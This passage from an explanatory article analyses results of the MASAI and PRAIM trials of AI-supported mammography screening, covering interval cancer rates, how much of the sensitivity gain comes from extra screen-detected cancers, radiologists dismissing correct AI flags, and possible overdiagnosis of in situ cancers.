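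The trial therefore showed that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but it did not prove that AI made them rarer. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes the result as a 12 percent reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, but the true effect could be anywhere from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

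Sensitivity rose clearly even though interval cancers did not clearly fall, because the increase came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. The interval cancer rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference of only about 11.

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 percent (338 of 431). About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding extra cancers, whether or not any of them would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening.

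### Why these totals do not reveal the cancers still lost

When a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, the programme loses part of the possible gain, but the woman is usually no worse off than she would have been without the software. The programme still finds more cancers as long as radiologists accept some correct flags and the software does not cause them to miss as many other cancers.

PRAIM counted only cancers found at screening, so it would have reported the same 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women whether the 1,156 rejected alerts included no cancers or 100. The rough estimate of 19 to 27 interval cancers among those alerts comes to about 0.1 per 1,000 women. That would be a tenth of the estimated gain from AI, though the estimate leaves out cancers that the next screening round will find.

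MASAI counted about 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and dismissals can have contributed to no more than these, plus any cancers that later rounds find. Most of the 82 probably did not involve a reader dismissing a recognisable cancer. In Lång's earlier review, 19 percent of interval cancers had a top score, were correctly marked and were visible in retrospect. The same share of 82 would be about 16 women, or 0.3 per 1,000. The true number should be lower, because readers using AI had presumably already caught some cancers of this kind.

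These are guesses based on other groups of women. A measurement would require the software's original marks, the readers' decisions and a review of each interval cancer. In Allegretto's report for AuntMinnieEurope, Kristina Lång said that the MASAI team is reviewing which interval cancers readers missed and whether they were visible in retrospect. The team is also running the AI on the control group's mammograms, which would show how readers handled high-scoring examinations when they could not see the score.

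### Extra cancers that might never have caused harm

Dismissing a flag on a cancer harms the patient only if finding the cancer would have helped her. If the cancer would never have caused harm, finding it would have led to surgery or other treatment with no benefit, and dismissing the flag spared her that treatment.

In situ cancers raise this concern most often, because many never become invasive. In PRAIM they accounted for more than half of the extra cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised in situ detection from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive detection rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but that increase could be due to chance. Some of the extra in situ cancers would have become invasive by the next screening, and finding those early is the purpose of the programme. The detection rate counts them together with the harmless ones.

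The extra cancers found in MASAI look more worth finding. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small invasive cancer that has not spread may have been caught early or may be growing very slowly.

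Counting both screening and interval cancers, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly equal numbers of women with cancer, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 65. Most of the difference must be cancers that doctors diagnosed earlier because of AI, or cancers that would otherwise never have been diagnosed, but the totals don't show how many were of each kind.

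Lång's team plans to study the next screening round. If the 65 extra cancers were early diagnoses, the AI group should have correspondingly fewer cancers in later rounds, provided both groups are then screened the same way. If the other group's total never catches up, some of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.
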